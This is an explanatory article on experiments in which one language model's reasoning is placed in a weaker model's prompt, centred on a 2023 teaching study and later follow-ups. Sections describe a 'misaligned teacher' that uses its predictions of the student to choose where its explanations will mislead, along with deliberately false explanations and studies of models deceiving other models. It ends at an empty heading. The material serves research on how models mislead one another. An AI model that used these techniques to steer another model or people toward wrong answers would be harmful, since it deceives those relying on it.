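# How a stronger language model's explanations help or mislead a weaker one

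## The experiment: putting a stronger model's reasoning in a weaker model's prompt

Researchers can put one language model's reasoning in another model's prompt, which may make the second model's answers better or worse. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested how much a stronger model's explanations help a weaker model, and whether a stronger model with bad aims could make the weaker one perform worse. The explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 3 to 8 percentage points. But when the stronger model chose the questions on which its explanations were likely to help least, the weaker model's accuracy on yes/no questions fell to about 50%, the same as random guessing.

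The experiment depends on chain of thought, the practice of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Models at the time did this when their prompt (the text a model receives and continues) contained a few solved examples with the reasoning written out. Since the reasoning is ordinary text, an experimenter can replace it with other text.

Saha and colleagues call the source of the pasted text the teacher, and the model that answers the question the student. An intervention replaces the student's own reasoning on one question with the teacher's explanation. The intervention budget is the share of test questions on which the teacher may intervene, and it ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. The budget reflects the fact that explaining takes effort in real teaching, and without a limit the teacher would not have to choose which questions to explain. Each explanation counts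 equally against the budget, regardless of length. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the student's answer matches the gold answer, which the dataset records as correct.

### The student's prompt

The set-up is easiest to see on StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning without saying what the steps are. The student's prompt opens with a few solved examples. One asks, "Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than Julius Caesar?" It then gives the facts that Caesar had three children, Genghis Khan had sixteen, and geneticists can trace DNA in men alive today back to Khan, and concludes, "So the answer is yes". The prompt ends with the test question and an empty answer line.

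Without an intervention, the student continues the pattern by writing a few facts of its own, then "So the answer is", then yes or no. With an intervention, the only change to the prompt is that the teacher's facts go on the answer line, where the student's would have been. The student then only has to complete "So the answer is".

The teacher produces its explanation in much the same way. It works through the question itself, using solved examples of the same kind, and the student receives this reasoning without the final answer. In this basic version, the teacher doesn't write its reasoning with the student in mind.

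Two sample explanations from the paper address whether Albany, Georgia, will reach 100,000 inhabitants before Albany, New York. The student's own text gives populations of 59,080 for the Georgia city and 365,040 for "New York", while the teacher's gives 59,058 and 328,058. Albany, New York, actually has about 100,000 people. The student answered no after either text, and no step of the procedure would have caught the false New York figures.

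The prompt doesn't mention a teacher or ask the student whether it trusts the text. The pasted facts appear where each solved example has its reasoning. On StrategyQA, the student can't check these facts or add reasoning of its own before it answers. It can only reject them by giving an answer that contradicts them. "Teaching" is therefore a loose term for what happens on a single question, because the experiment measures how much a finished piece of reasoning determines the answer a model gives next.

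### Models and datasets

The experiment used models from two publicly available families. Google's Flan-T5 was tested in two sizes, Large and XL, and Meta's LLaMA in three, with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The smallest model, Flan-T5-Large, has 780 million parameters. Each result is the average of at least three runs.

All of these models are weak by 2026 standards. LLaMA-7B solved fewer than 10% of the grade-school arithmetic problems in the experiment. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a newer model with less than a tenth as many parameters, on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. It solved 15.6% of them.

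The experiment used two other datasets besides StrategyQA. CommonsenseQA has five choices per question, and its human-written explanations give reasons for the right choice and against the wrong ones. One sample question is about what a person might see at the scene of a brutal killing. Its explanation supports "bloody mess" and rules out each of the other four options, which leaves the student little to work out.

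GSM8k, the set of arithmetic problems, raised a different difficulty because a full solution includes the answer. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver has to find the total. The first step is 48/2 = 24, and the second is 48 + 24 = 72, which is the answer. Saha and colleagues therefore gave the student only the first step of the teacher's solution, as a hint, and let the student write the rest.

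Later work suggests they were right to worry. Cheng and colleagues gave weaker models increasingly long portions, ten in all, of a stronger model's reasoning on AIME problems. In one version, the weaker model had to answer immediately from the text it had received, much like a StrategyQA student. In 94.5% of the cases where it got the right answer, it did so only after the text had stated that answer. In another version, the weaker model could continue reasoning, and 88.1% of the first correct answers came before the text stated the answer. A partial solution can evidently help a model that is able to reason further from it.

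### How much the explanations helped

The table compares the student's accuracy when it uses its own reasoning on every question (a budget of 0%) with its accuracy when it uses the teacher's reasoning on every question (100%). For budgets in between, the experimenters randomly chose which questions came with the teacher's reasoning. They tested choosing the questions deliberately in a separate experiment.

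| Dataset | Student | Teacher | Own reasoning (%) | Teacher's reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| StrategyQA | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B | 61.1 | 69.4 |
| StrategyQA | Flan-T5-Large | LLaMA-65B | 58.5 | 67.0 |
| StrategyQA | Flan-T5-Large | Human | 58.5 | 82.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | 84.8 | 89.7 |
| GSM8k (first step only) | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | 9.6 | 12.3 |
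| GSM8k (first step only) | LLaMA-7B | Human | 9.6 | 21.1 |

The best-supported gain from a model teacher on StrategyQA is LLaMA's 8 points, which is statistically significant (p = 0.01). The 4.5-point gain for Flan-T5-Large with Flan-T5-XL as its teacher is less certain, since accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 to 2.5 points. The gain from a model teacher on GSM8k is even smaller.

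None of these students matched its teacher's accuracy. On StrategyQA, the teachers Flan-T5-XL and LLaMA-65B score 68.1% and 77.6% alone, so using the teacher's reasoning closed roughly half the gap in each family. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports a similar shortfall on competition mathematics, where weaker models improved substantially with a stronger model's reasoning but recovered less of that model's accuracy than stronger recipients did.

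Flan-T5-Large gained more from LLaMA-65B than from Flan-T5-XL, probably because LLaMA-65B was right more often, whether or not it explained things more clearly. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) give a reason to doubt that better models write better explanations. They collected reasoning from 12 newer models, gave small models progressively longer openings of it, and measured how often the small models then got the answer right. They used only problems that all the large models had solved, so no model could help more by being right more often. The more accurate a model was, the less its reasoning tended to help, though the relation was weak (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve and came eleventh for helpfulness.

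Human explanations did far better than either model's. With human-written facts, Flan-T5-Large reached 82.0%, higher than LLaMA-65B's accuracy with its own reasoning. Saha and colleagues treat the human teacher as a ceiling for what a model teacher might achieve, and 82.0% is a high one. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), the paper that introduced StrategyQA, reports that its authors failed on about 13% of the 100 questions they answered with access to Wikipedia.

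The comparison somewhat favors the human explanations, because they explain why the gold answer is correct, whereas a model teacher has to find the answer first and often gets it wrong. But nobody wrote the human explanations for a particular student, and ones tailored to a student might help even more. A student that already does well may have nothing to gain. On CommonsenseQA, Flan-T5-XL scored 92.4% alone and 92.2% with human explanations.

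In the GSM8k hint experiment, a human first step more than doubled LLaMA-7B's score. Results from newer models are mixed. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) found that Qwen3-0.6B began to solve problems it had previously failed when given as little as 20% of a larger model's reasoning. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave ten models the first 20% to 80% of correct solutions by stronger models, and no model solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems common to all ten.

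Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of problems. Li and Goyal kept only problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts. The 9.2% figure covers only the problems that met this criterion for all ten models. When each model was tested on its own set of such problems, the best score was 35%. A hint seems to help a student much more when it was already close to a solution than when it was far from one.

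### When the weaker model does the explaining

Saha and colleagues also tested smaller models as teachers for larger ones. Flan-T5-XL's accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 68.1% to 61.9% when it had to answer from Flan-T5-Large's explanations. LLaMA-65B's fell from 77.6% to 69.1% with LLaMA-7B's explanations, and to 62.2% with Flan-T5-Large's, a drop of more than 15 points. These explanations were the smaller models' best attempts and were not designed to mislead.

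On StrategyQA, the two directions scored nearly the same within each model family. The small Flan-T5 scored 63.0% with the large one's reasoning, and the large one scored 61.9% with the small one's. For LLaMA, the figures were 69.4% and 69.1%. Which model wrote the facts mattered about as much as which model drew the conclusion. On GSM8k, where the student does most of the solving itself, the stronger student with the weaker model's hint scored higher (14.3% against 12.3%). On CommonsenseQA, where the explanations go through the answer options, the weaker student with the stronger model's explanation scored higher (89.7% against 85.2%).

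In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) studied five newer models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that were trained to reason at length before they answer. They put one model's reasoning in another's prompt. Their main test used 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which give a patient's notes and ask for a clinical value. To stop the receiving model from copying the result, they had a separate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, delete every sentence of the reasoning that stated the answer and leave the rest word for word.

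Again, a stronger model's reasoning raised scores and a weaker model's lowered them. OpenThinker-7B scored 0.24 with its own reasoning and 0.44 with that of GPT-OSS-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.43 with its own reasoning, 0.45 with none, and 0.24 with that of Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-20B therefore did much worse with the weaker model's reasoning than with no reasoning, and its ability to answer those questions correctly unaided did not protect it from the bad reasoning.

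Deleting the stated answers lowered the scores of some students but not others. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.14 with its own reasoning, 0.39 with GPT-OSS-20B's full text, and 0.26 with that text after the answers were deleted, so about half of its apparent gain came from seeing the answers. OpenThinker-7B did no worse without the stated answers (0.44, against 0.40 with them), so its improvement must have come from the reasoning.

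The harm also depends on the task. In a second test, Pal and colleagues had the models infer an instruction from five examples of its use. They scored each answer by its similarity to the true instruction. The average score stayed between 0.57 and 0.61, whichever model supplied the reasoning.

Pal and colleagues also measured how often different models gave the same answer. On the medical questions, agreement rose from 25% to as much as 66% when the models were given the same reasoning. Some of this was agreement on a wrong answer, even when the reasoning never mentioned that answer. Agreement among models given the same explanation is therefore poor evidence that the explanation is sound. People may also favor explanations that make models agree. Fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers rated reasoning produced in four ways, and their ratings followed how much agreement the reasoning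 produced more closely than how accurate it made the models.

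## Choosing when to explain, and fitting the explanation to the student

When the experimenters chose at random which questions the teacher would explain, some explanations covered questions the student would have answered correctly anyway, and others replaced good reasoning with bad. Saha and colleagues then kept the same explanations but had the teacher choose which questions to use them on.

### Ranking questions by expected utility

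An explanation is useful if it raises the probability that the student assigns to the gold answer. The teacher has to estimate this increase before explaining anything, using a few examples of how the student behaves. Each example contains a question, the student's own reasoning and answer, the teacher's reasoning, and the student's answer after reading that reasoning.

The examples go into two prompts, which both ask the teacher to simulate an AI model's answer. In one, the examples show the student using its own reasoning, and the teacher writes the reasoning and answer that the student would probably produce for a new question. In the other, the examples show the student using the teacher's reasoning. The teacher's explanation of the new question is already in place, and only the answer is missing. The probability of the gold answer is c_pre in the first simulation and c_post in the second.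 The expected utility of explaining the question is the difference:

U = c_post − c_pre

The teacher ranks all the test questions by U and explains them from the top until the budget runs out. Suppose that it may explain two of these five questions (the numbers are invented):

| Question | c_pre | c_post | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.65 | +0.20 |
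| D | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.25 | +0.10 |

The teacher explains A and C, and the student will then probably get everything but E right. If the teacher chose questions only by high c_post, it would waste an explanation on B, which the student can already answer. If it chose only by low c_pre, it would waste an explanation on E, where the explanation isn't enough. Explaining D would probably turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a teacher intended to harm the student's accuracy would explain D first.

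The next table gives results on StrategyQA, with Flan-T5-XL teaching Flan-T5-Large. The last column uses the student's actual confidence with and without each explanation instead of the teacher's estimates. That would defeat the purpose of a budget, because the student must see every explanation first, but it shows how much a perfect ranking could achieve.

| Intervention budget | Random choice (%) | Expected utility (%) | Student's true confidences (%) |
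|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.5 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| 20% | 60.4 | 67.8 | 76.6 |
| 40% | 61.1 | 71.3 | 80.8 |
| 60% | 61.0 | 71.2 | 81.5 |
| 80% | 64.3 | 69.9 | 78.6 |
| 100% | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

The student did better with a fifth of the explanations than with all of them. Ranking by the difference between the two confidences also worked better than ranking by either alone, which gave 64.2% for c_pre and 64.8% for c_post at a 20% budget. Ranking by the teacher's confidence in its own answer gave 58.7%, about the same as no teaching, because it doesn't account for what the student can already do.

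On two other datasets, explaining some of the questions also worked better than explaining all of them. On CommonsenseQA, the student's accuracy peaked at 91.3% when the teacher explained 80% of the questions and fell to 89.7% when it explained them all. On GSM8k, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 14.1% with hints on the 40% of questions where their expected utility was highest, and to 12.3% with hints on every question.

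### Why additional explanations can lower accuracy

Accuracy falls from 71.3% to 63.0% with a larger budget, which only adds explanations, because explanations help on many questions and hurt on many others. An explanation rescues a question if the student is wrong with its own reasoning and right with the teacher's, and spoils it if the reverse is true. Explaining everything raises accuracy from 58.5% to 63.0%, so rescued questions outnumber spoiled ones by 4.5 per 100.

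We can use the 81.5% in the last column to calculate the minimum share of questions on which the teacher's explanations help or mislead the student. The student can answer every question it got right in that column with either its own reasoning or the teacher's. It answers 58.5% of questions correctly with its own reasoning, so the teacher's explanations must correct a wrong answer on at least 81.5 − 58.5 = 23% of questions. It answers 63.0% correctly with the teacher's explanations, so they must change a right answer to a wrong one on at least 81.5 − 63.0 = 18.5%. Saha and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their figures.

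A good ranking puts the questions where an explanation hurts the student last, but a budget of 100% forces the teacher to explain those too. When the ranking used the student's true confidences, explaining the final fifth of the questions lowered the student's accuracy by 15.6 points.

Some rescues may not reflect anything the student understood. The questions are yes/no, so 58.5% isn't far above guessing. If the student's two sets of answers had these accuracies but were otherwise unrelated, about 26 questions in 100 would count as rescued and 22 as spoiled, which is close to the minimums above. Some of what the ranking achieves may therefore come from picking whichever of two unreliable answers happens to be right, which requires already knowing the right answer.

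### When the teacher does not know the answers

The teacher had the gold answers in this test, and needed them to calculate U, because c_pre and c_post are both confidences in the gold answer. But a teacher with the gold answers could simply give them to the student, so Saha and colleagues repeated the test with the teacher's own answers instead.

| Model family | Budget | Random choice (%) | Utility from gold answers (%) | Utility from teacher's answers (%) |
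|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 20% | 60.4 | 67.8 | 62.3 |
| Flan-T5 | 40% | 61.1 | 71.3 | 62.4 |
| LLaMA | 20% | 62.3 | 66.5 | 66.2 |
| LLaMA | 40% | 64.9 | 70.2 | 67.4 |

At a 40% budget, Flan-T5's advantage over random choice shrank from about 10 points to 1.3, and LLaMA's from 5.3 to 2.5. Question D in the invented example shows what goes wrong. The student has 0.85 confidence in the right answer, so if the teacher has the wrong answer to D, it calculates the student's confidence in the correct answer as 0.15. The teacher's explanation would raise that figure to 0.60, which makes U +0.45 instead of −0.45 and moves D from the bottom of the ranking to second place. On a yes/no question, a mistaken teacher always gets the sign of U backward, so the questions it ranks highest for explanation include those where its explanation will do the most damage.

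The LLaMA student probably lost less because its teacher makes fewer mistakes. LLaMA-65B is wrong on about 22% of the questions, compared with about 32% for Flan-T5-XL. At a 20% budget, the LLaMA student still gained 5 points over no teaching (p = 0.02).

For a teacher without the answers, then, expected utility predicts how far an explanation will move the student toward the teacher's opinion. Choosing questions this way can save effort, because a few well-chosen explanations bring much of the benefit of explaining everything, but it does little to raise the student's highest accuracy. The Flan-T5 student never exceeded the 63.0% it scored when the teacher explained every question, and the LLaMA student's best score was 70.6%, against 69.4% with every question explained. A simpler rule, explaining the questions on which the student reported the least confidence, did at least as well for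 Flan-T5 at larger budgets. It reached 65.1% accuracy at a 60% budget without using gold answers.

Gold answers can make a weak teacher useful to a stronger student. Explanations from the smaller Flan-T5-Large lowered Flan-T5-XL's accuracy when the questions to explain were chosen at random. When the smaller model used the gold answers to rank the questions by expected utility, its explanations raised the larger model's accuracy from 68.1% to 72.6% at a 60% budget. The same arithmetic as before implies that the smaller model's explanations rescue at least 13 questions in 100 and spoil at least 19. The smaller model answers only 58.5% of the questions correctly by itself, and the ranking depends on the gold answers to separate its good explanations from its bad ones.

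Much stronger teachers also do better when they are told whether the student is right. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, showed four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model's reasoning on 1,500 problems in mathematics, debugging and brain teasers. The reasoning appeared 50 characters at a time, and the teacher could step in once per problem. The teachers stepped in on 90% of the problems. Of these interventions, 25.5% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% turned a right answer into a wrong one. When the teachers instead saw the student's whole attempt and were told whether its answer was correct, they stepped in on 54% of the problems and turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 1.2%. These proportions are much better than Flan-T5's, though these students could continue reasoning after the intervention.

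Another way to avoid bad estimates is to try the explanation out. In *DICE*, Pal, Ji and Srihari (2026) calculated the same kind of difference for mathematics tutoring by running a simulated student several times after a tutor's remark and several times without it. A second model scored the student's progress. Nearly half of the interventions recommended in the training data had no benefit or did harm. The paper attributes this to the annotators having the solution in front of them, which made stepping in always look justified. A tutor trained on their labels learns to intervene as readily without having the solution. Training on the measured differences cut unnecessary interventions to almost none. Recognizing errors remained hard, and on single problems the best version still accepted about one in three wrong responses.

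### Writing for a particular student

So far, the teacher has chosen which questions to explain based on the student, but it has not adapted the explanations themselves. To personalize them, Saha and colleagues changed the examples in the teacher's prompt. They used only questions that the student had answered wrongly with its own reasoning but correctly with a human explanation. Each example showed both the student's reasoning and the human explanation, so the teacher could imitate explanations that had corrected this student. The ordinary teacher's prompt contained randomly chosen human explanations.

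One of the sample questions is whether Brooke Shields could succeed at the University of Pennsylvania. LLaMA-65B's ordinary explanation described her as an American actress and the university as a private Ivy League institution, and LLaMA-7B answered no. Given the personalized explanation, "Brooke Shields attended Princeton University", it answered yes. The personalized samples tend to be shorter and closer to the point. But the researchers selected pairs in which personalization had worked, and the Princeton fact would help any student model that had learned that the two universities are comparable, not just LLaMA-7B.

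Personalization produced small gains when the teacher explained 20% of the questions, chosen by expected utility. It raised the Flan-T5 student's accuracy from 67.8% to 69.3% and the LLaMA student's from 66.5% to 69.0%. The standard deviation of these accuracies between runs was 1.3 to 1.5 points, about the size of the Flan-T5 gain. When the teacher explained every question, personalized and ordinary explanations performed about the same, at 62.7% and 63.0% for Flan-T5 and 69.6% and 69.4% for LLaMA. If personalized explanations had suited the students better in general, they should have helped there too.

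This result is the weakest of the paper's positive findings, yet the title's claim that teacher explanations improve students "via Personalization" depends on it. In the first version, from June 2023, the phrase was "via Theory of Mind", the psychologists' term for working out what someone else knows or believes. Saha and colleagues had changed it by November. The later wording is safer, because a prompt full of successful explanations could improve the teacher's writing without the teacher inferring anything about the student.

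*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models make such inferences when they teach. The learner moves down a network of points worth different rewards and knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the learner's route and can reveal one connection. Most models' choices best matched those of an ideal teacher that works out from the route which connections the learner doesn't know. Human teachers had been helped by marking three connections that the learner probably didn't know, but the same step did not reliably improve the models' later choices and sometimes made them worse. The paper cautions that a model could have learned a shortcut that imitates the ideal teacher without representing the learner's knowledge.

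### Teaching for questions that come later

All the gains above are on questions that the teacher explained. To test whether the explanations also help the student with other questions, Saha and colleagues had LLaMA-65B explain two practice questions in each of five rounds. The explained questions were the only solved examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt, and the student then reasoned through the test questions without the teacher's help.

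With the teacher's explanations in the examples, the student's accuracy rose from 55.7% after one round to 61.6% after five. With only questions and answers, it never exceeded 59.0%, and with the student's own explanations, it drifted down from 56.1% to 53.9%. Results varied between runs by several points, and after the third round the teacher's explanations were only one point better than none. But the final 61.6% is about what the same student scored with human-written examples (61.1%), so the teacher was an adequate substitute for the people who usually write them. The student itself hadn't changed, so removing the examples from its prompt would remove the benefit.

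Later work extended this kind of teaching to agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In *Teaching the Harness*, Liu and Wu (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write lessons for a student model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The lessons were short procedures that the student could consult once the teacher was no longer available. The student's tasks involved files, stock inventories, arithmetic and code, and each allowed at most ten steps. In their method, Student-Aware Teaching, the teacher recorded the student's successes and failures, listed possible reasons for them, and tested those reasons with small experiments. A comparison teacher also learned from the student's failures but kept no such profile and ran no experiments.

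The student completed 75.0% of new tasks without lessons, 81.0% with lessons from the comparison teacher and 86.5% with lessons from the student-aware teacher. These are averages of four runs that differed widely. The student-aware teacher led the comparison teacher by 10.0 points in one run and by 0.8 in another. Much of the variation came from the comparison teacher's results, which ranged from 75.8% to 86.7%, while the student-aware teacher's ranged from 85.0% to 87.5%.

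The profile can help a smaller student, as it did with Qwen3-8B, which kept running out of steps when it had to restock an inventory. Its teacher, Qwen3-14B, varied the size of the inventory and found that the student could handle two items but failed with five or more. The teacher then wrote a procedure that fetches all the stock levels in one query, and the student's success on inventory tasks rose from 8.3% to 91.7%. With the comparison teacher's instructions to check the items one by one, the student completed none of the tasks.

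Liu and Wu also swapped lessons between students, a test that the 2023 experiment lacked. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 93.3% of tasks with the lessons written for it and 83.3% with those written for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini also did better with its own lessons, by 3.3 points, although it had less room to improve. The swap is better evidence for personalization than the sample explanations from 2023, because both sets of lessons came from the same teacher and the same method. Some students gained nothing from being studied. Qwen3-1.7B stayed at 11.7% whatever the teacher did, and GPT-5.4-Mini, which completed 88.9% of tasks unaided, did equally well with either teacher's lessons.

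A teacher given a false profile of the student did worse than one given no profile. In four further runs, Liu and Wu gave the teacher a profile that described the student, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, either as a leading model that hardly needed teaching or as a tiny one that needed everything spelled out. The teacher also saw the student's real attempts but could not revise the profile. All 48 lessons it wrote failed the admission test that every lesson had to pass before the student could use it. The comparison teacher, which had no profile, had regularly written lessons that passed.

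The admission test works like expected utility, except that it measures a lesson's effect instead of predicting it. The student attempts up to four practice tasks with and without the lesson, and the lesson is kept only if it raises the number of successes. This protects the student from a teacher that misunderstands it, which nothing in the 2023 experiment did. The protection is sometimes weak, since eight of the twelve accepted lessons that Liu and Wu examined in full had passed because of a single task. The test also depends on knowing what counts as success. Every task came with a program that checked the result, which served the same purpose as the gold answers used with Flan-T5 and LLaMA.

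## How a misaligned teacher lowers the student to chance

A teacher that can predict where its explanations will help a student can also predict where they will hurt. In one experiment, Saha and colleagues used these predictions to harm the student with ordinary explanations, and its performance fell to chance. In a separate experiment, they had the teacher write false explanations, but the student's performance stayed above chance. Their abstract covers both experiments with the claim that misaligned teachers can lower a student to random chance "by intentionally misleading them". Both experiments used StrategyQA, with Flan-T5-XL teaching Flan-T5-Large.

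### Ordinary explanations on the wrong questions

In the first experiment, the teacher again ranked the questions by expected utility, but started from the bottom, with the questions that the student would probably get right only without its help. Nothing else changed. The experimenters did not instruct the teacher model to do harm, and "misaligned" describes only the order in which they used its explanations.

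The table compares this with ordinary helpful teaching and with the second experiment. All figures are the student's accuracy.

| Intervention budget | Ordinary explanations, least useful first (%) | Ordinary explanations, most useful first (%) | False explanations, most useful first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.5 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| 20% | 53.0 | 67.8 | 67.0 |
| 40% | 51.1 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| 60% | 50.8 | 71.2 | 68.7 |
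| 80% | 53.4 | 69.9 | 66.7 |
| 100% | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.7 |

The first fifth of the explanations lowered the student's accuracy by 5.5 points. The next two fifths lowered it by only about 2 more, because explanations made little difference on the questions ranked next. Beyond 60%, the teacher had to explain questions on which its explanations help, and the last fifth alone raised accuracy by 9 points.

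At a budget of 100%, the order no longer matters, and the student does better than with no teacher because the explanations correct more answers than they spoil. (The first two columns should match in the last row, and the half-point gap is well within the variation between runs.) A teacher can therefore do harm this way only if it leaves many questions unexplained.

### False explanations on well-chosen questions

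The second experiment kept the helpful order but changed the explanations. Saha and colleagues altered correct human explanations by hand so that they still sounded plausible but supported the wrong answer. One question asks whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. The correct explanation is that bending can make back pain worse and that strawberries grow close to the ground, so the answer is no. The altered version keeps the first fact but has strawberries growing "high up on the tree", which suggests yes. The teacher's prompt contained altered explanations like this one, with wrong answers, and the teacher imitated them when writing new ones.

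When the teacher explained 20% to 80% of the questions, the student's accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower with false explanations than with honest ones. It was still 8 to 11 points higher than with no teacher, partly because the teacher was explaining questions chosen to benefit the student. The choice of questions can't be the whole reason, because accuracy was only 0.2 points lower with false explanations than with honest ones when the teacher explained every question.

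Flan-T5-XL probably wasn't good at writing false explanations. To write one like the strawberry example, a model has to know the relevant fact, recognize that the answer depends on it, and change only that fact. Saha and colleagues don't report how many of the teacher's explanations were false. They write that more than half of the explanations made the student's answer wrong, but this can't be true of the full set, because when the student received an explanation for every question, it answered 62.7% correctly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that students can resist false explanations.

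### What a score of 50% means

The student started at 58.5% accuracy on yes/no questions, so it dropped less than 8 points in falling to chance. LLaMA-65B's accuracy fell about twice as far when it had to use Flan-T5-Large's explanations, even though those weren't meant to mislead it.

When the student scored 50%, its answers still depended on the text in its prompt, but about half of them were wrong. It wasn't guessing at random, because the models always produced the most probable next word and the same prompt would get the same answer every time. Its score could also fall below 50%.

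We can use the results of helpful teaching to estimate how far the student's accuracy could fall. Suppose that one teacher explains some of the questions and a second teacher explains the rest. Between them, the student answers every question once with its own reasoning and once with the teacher's. The two accuracies must therefore add up to the student's accuracy with no explanations (58.5%) plus its accuracy with all of them (63.0%), which is 121.5%. Explaining the most useful 40% of questions gave 71.3%, so explaining the other 60% should give 121.5 − 71.3 = 50.2%. The harmful experiment measured 50.8%, about what the helpful results implied.

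The best helpful result, 81.5%, came from ranking questions by the student's true confidences. Explaining only the questions that this ranking left out would give:

58.5 + 63.0 − 81.5 = 40.0%

A teacher with perfect knowledge of the student could thus lower its accuracy to 40% or less, using ordinary explanations. The figure could be lower because 81.5% is only the best result at the budgets tested, and choosing questions more finely might have produced a higher one. But the explanations wouldn't have to be very persuasive to lower accuracy to 40%, since two unrelated sets of answers with these accuracies would both be right on only about 37% of questions.

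The same calculation gives estimates for cases where Saha and colleagues tested only helpful teaching. For each ranking, the table shows the lowest accuracy that reversing it would produce at the budgets they used.

| Student and dataset | Basis of the ranking | No teaching (%) | Lowest accuracy, calculated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large, StrategyQA | Estimates, with gold answers | 58.5 | 50.2 |
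| Flan-T5-Large, StrategyQA | Estimates, with teacher's answers | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Flan-T5-Large, StrategyQA | True confidences, with gold answers | 58.5 | 40.0 |
| LLaMA-7B, StrategyQA | Estimates, with gold answers | 61.1 | 57.8 |
| LLaMA-7B, StrategyQA | Estimates, with teacher's answers | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| Flan-T5-Large, CommonsenseQA | Estimates, with gold answers | 84.8 | 83.2 |
| Flan-T5-Large, CommonsenseQA | True confidences, with gold answers | 84.8 | 78.9 |

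These figures are rough, since the StrategyQA results vary by up to 3 or 4 points between runs. But they suggest that the fall to chance is specific to the Flan-T5 pair on StrategyQA. The same strategy would lower LLaMA-7B's accuracy by only about 3 points. On CommonsenseQA, where guessing would score 20%, even a teacher with perfect knowledge of the student would lower the student's accuracy only to about 79%.

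The gold answers matter just as much. A Flan-T5 teacher that relied on its own answers would do no harm, because it is wrong too often to identify which explanations will mislead the student.

Saha and colleagues never combined the two manipulations by using false explanations where they would do the most damage. Reversing the order in the second experiment would have left the student at about 51%, no lower than with ordinary explanations. A teacher better at writing false explanations could presumably do much more harm.

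### Later tests of wrong explanations

Neither experiment appears to have been directly replicated. Later studies have tested wrong explanations in other ways, and the results range from almost no loss of accuracy to accuracy far below chance.

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, prompts that opened with six solved examples. They swapped the explanations among the examples, so that each question and answer came with the explanation for a different example. Average accuracy over the datasets fell by 4 to 10 points, depending on who had written the explanations. Explanations from a different dataset lowered it by 7.5 points.

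The models did fairly well despite the mismatched explanations, but they had an easier task than the StrategyQA student. These explanations were only in the examples, and each model could still reason about the test question itself. The drops are also measured against results with examples chosen because their explanations seemed to reflect the model's actual reasoning, though choosing them this way improved results by only about 1 point on average.

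Explanations that argue for a wrong answer to the test question lower accuracy much more. In *An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception*, Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) had models judge whether a proposed answer to an exam question was correct. The models first read another model's explanation supporting the wrong verdict. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from almost 70% to 20%, below the 50% that guessing would score.

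Two differences from the strawberry experiment probably account for most of this. Every explanation was meant to argue for the wrong verdict, and it could state that verdict outright, while the StrategyQA explanations left the conclusion to the student. Even without an explanation, the bare statement that an answer was correct or incorrect misled the smallest model, Llama-2 7B, very effectively. Bare statements misled GPT-3.5 much less. More capable models were also somewhat harder to mislead with full explanations, but all four models in the study were vulnerable.

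Newer models resist some errors almost completely. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a GSM8k problem, with one calculation altered (9 × 4 = 15, for example), and had them finish it.

| Model | Accuracy with correct steps (%) | Accuracy with one false step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
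| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

In one sample, GPT-4o-mini accepted that 42 + 14 = 54 and carried the error through to its answer. Gemini 3 Flash, which lost no accuracy overall, called a similar error a typo and recalculated. But a false sum is unusually easy to catch because a model can check it from the numbers on the page, while rejecting the claim that strawberries grow on trees requires outside knowledge.

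A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee resistance either. Li and Goyal interrupted 15 models' reasoning on questions the models could normally solve and inserted part of their reasoning about a different question. On mathematics problems that all the models could solve, AM-Thinking-32B, the best of them at mathematics, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B, one of the weaker models, recovered 98.4%. The inserted text was irrelevant rather than false, so the experiment tested distraction more than deception. Some of the difference came from training, because models trained on another model's correct solutions also picked up its difficulty in recovering.

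### Misleading with true statements

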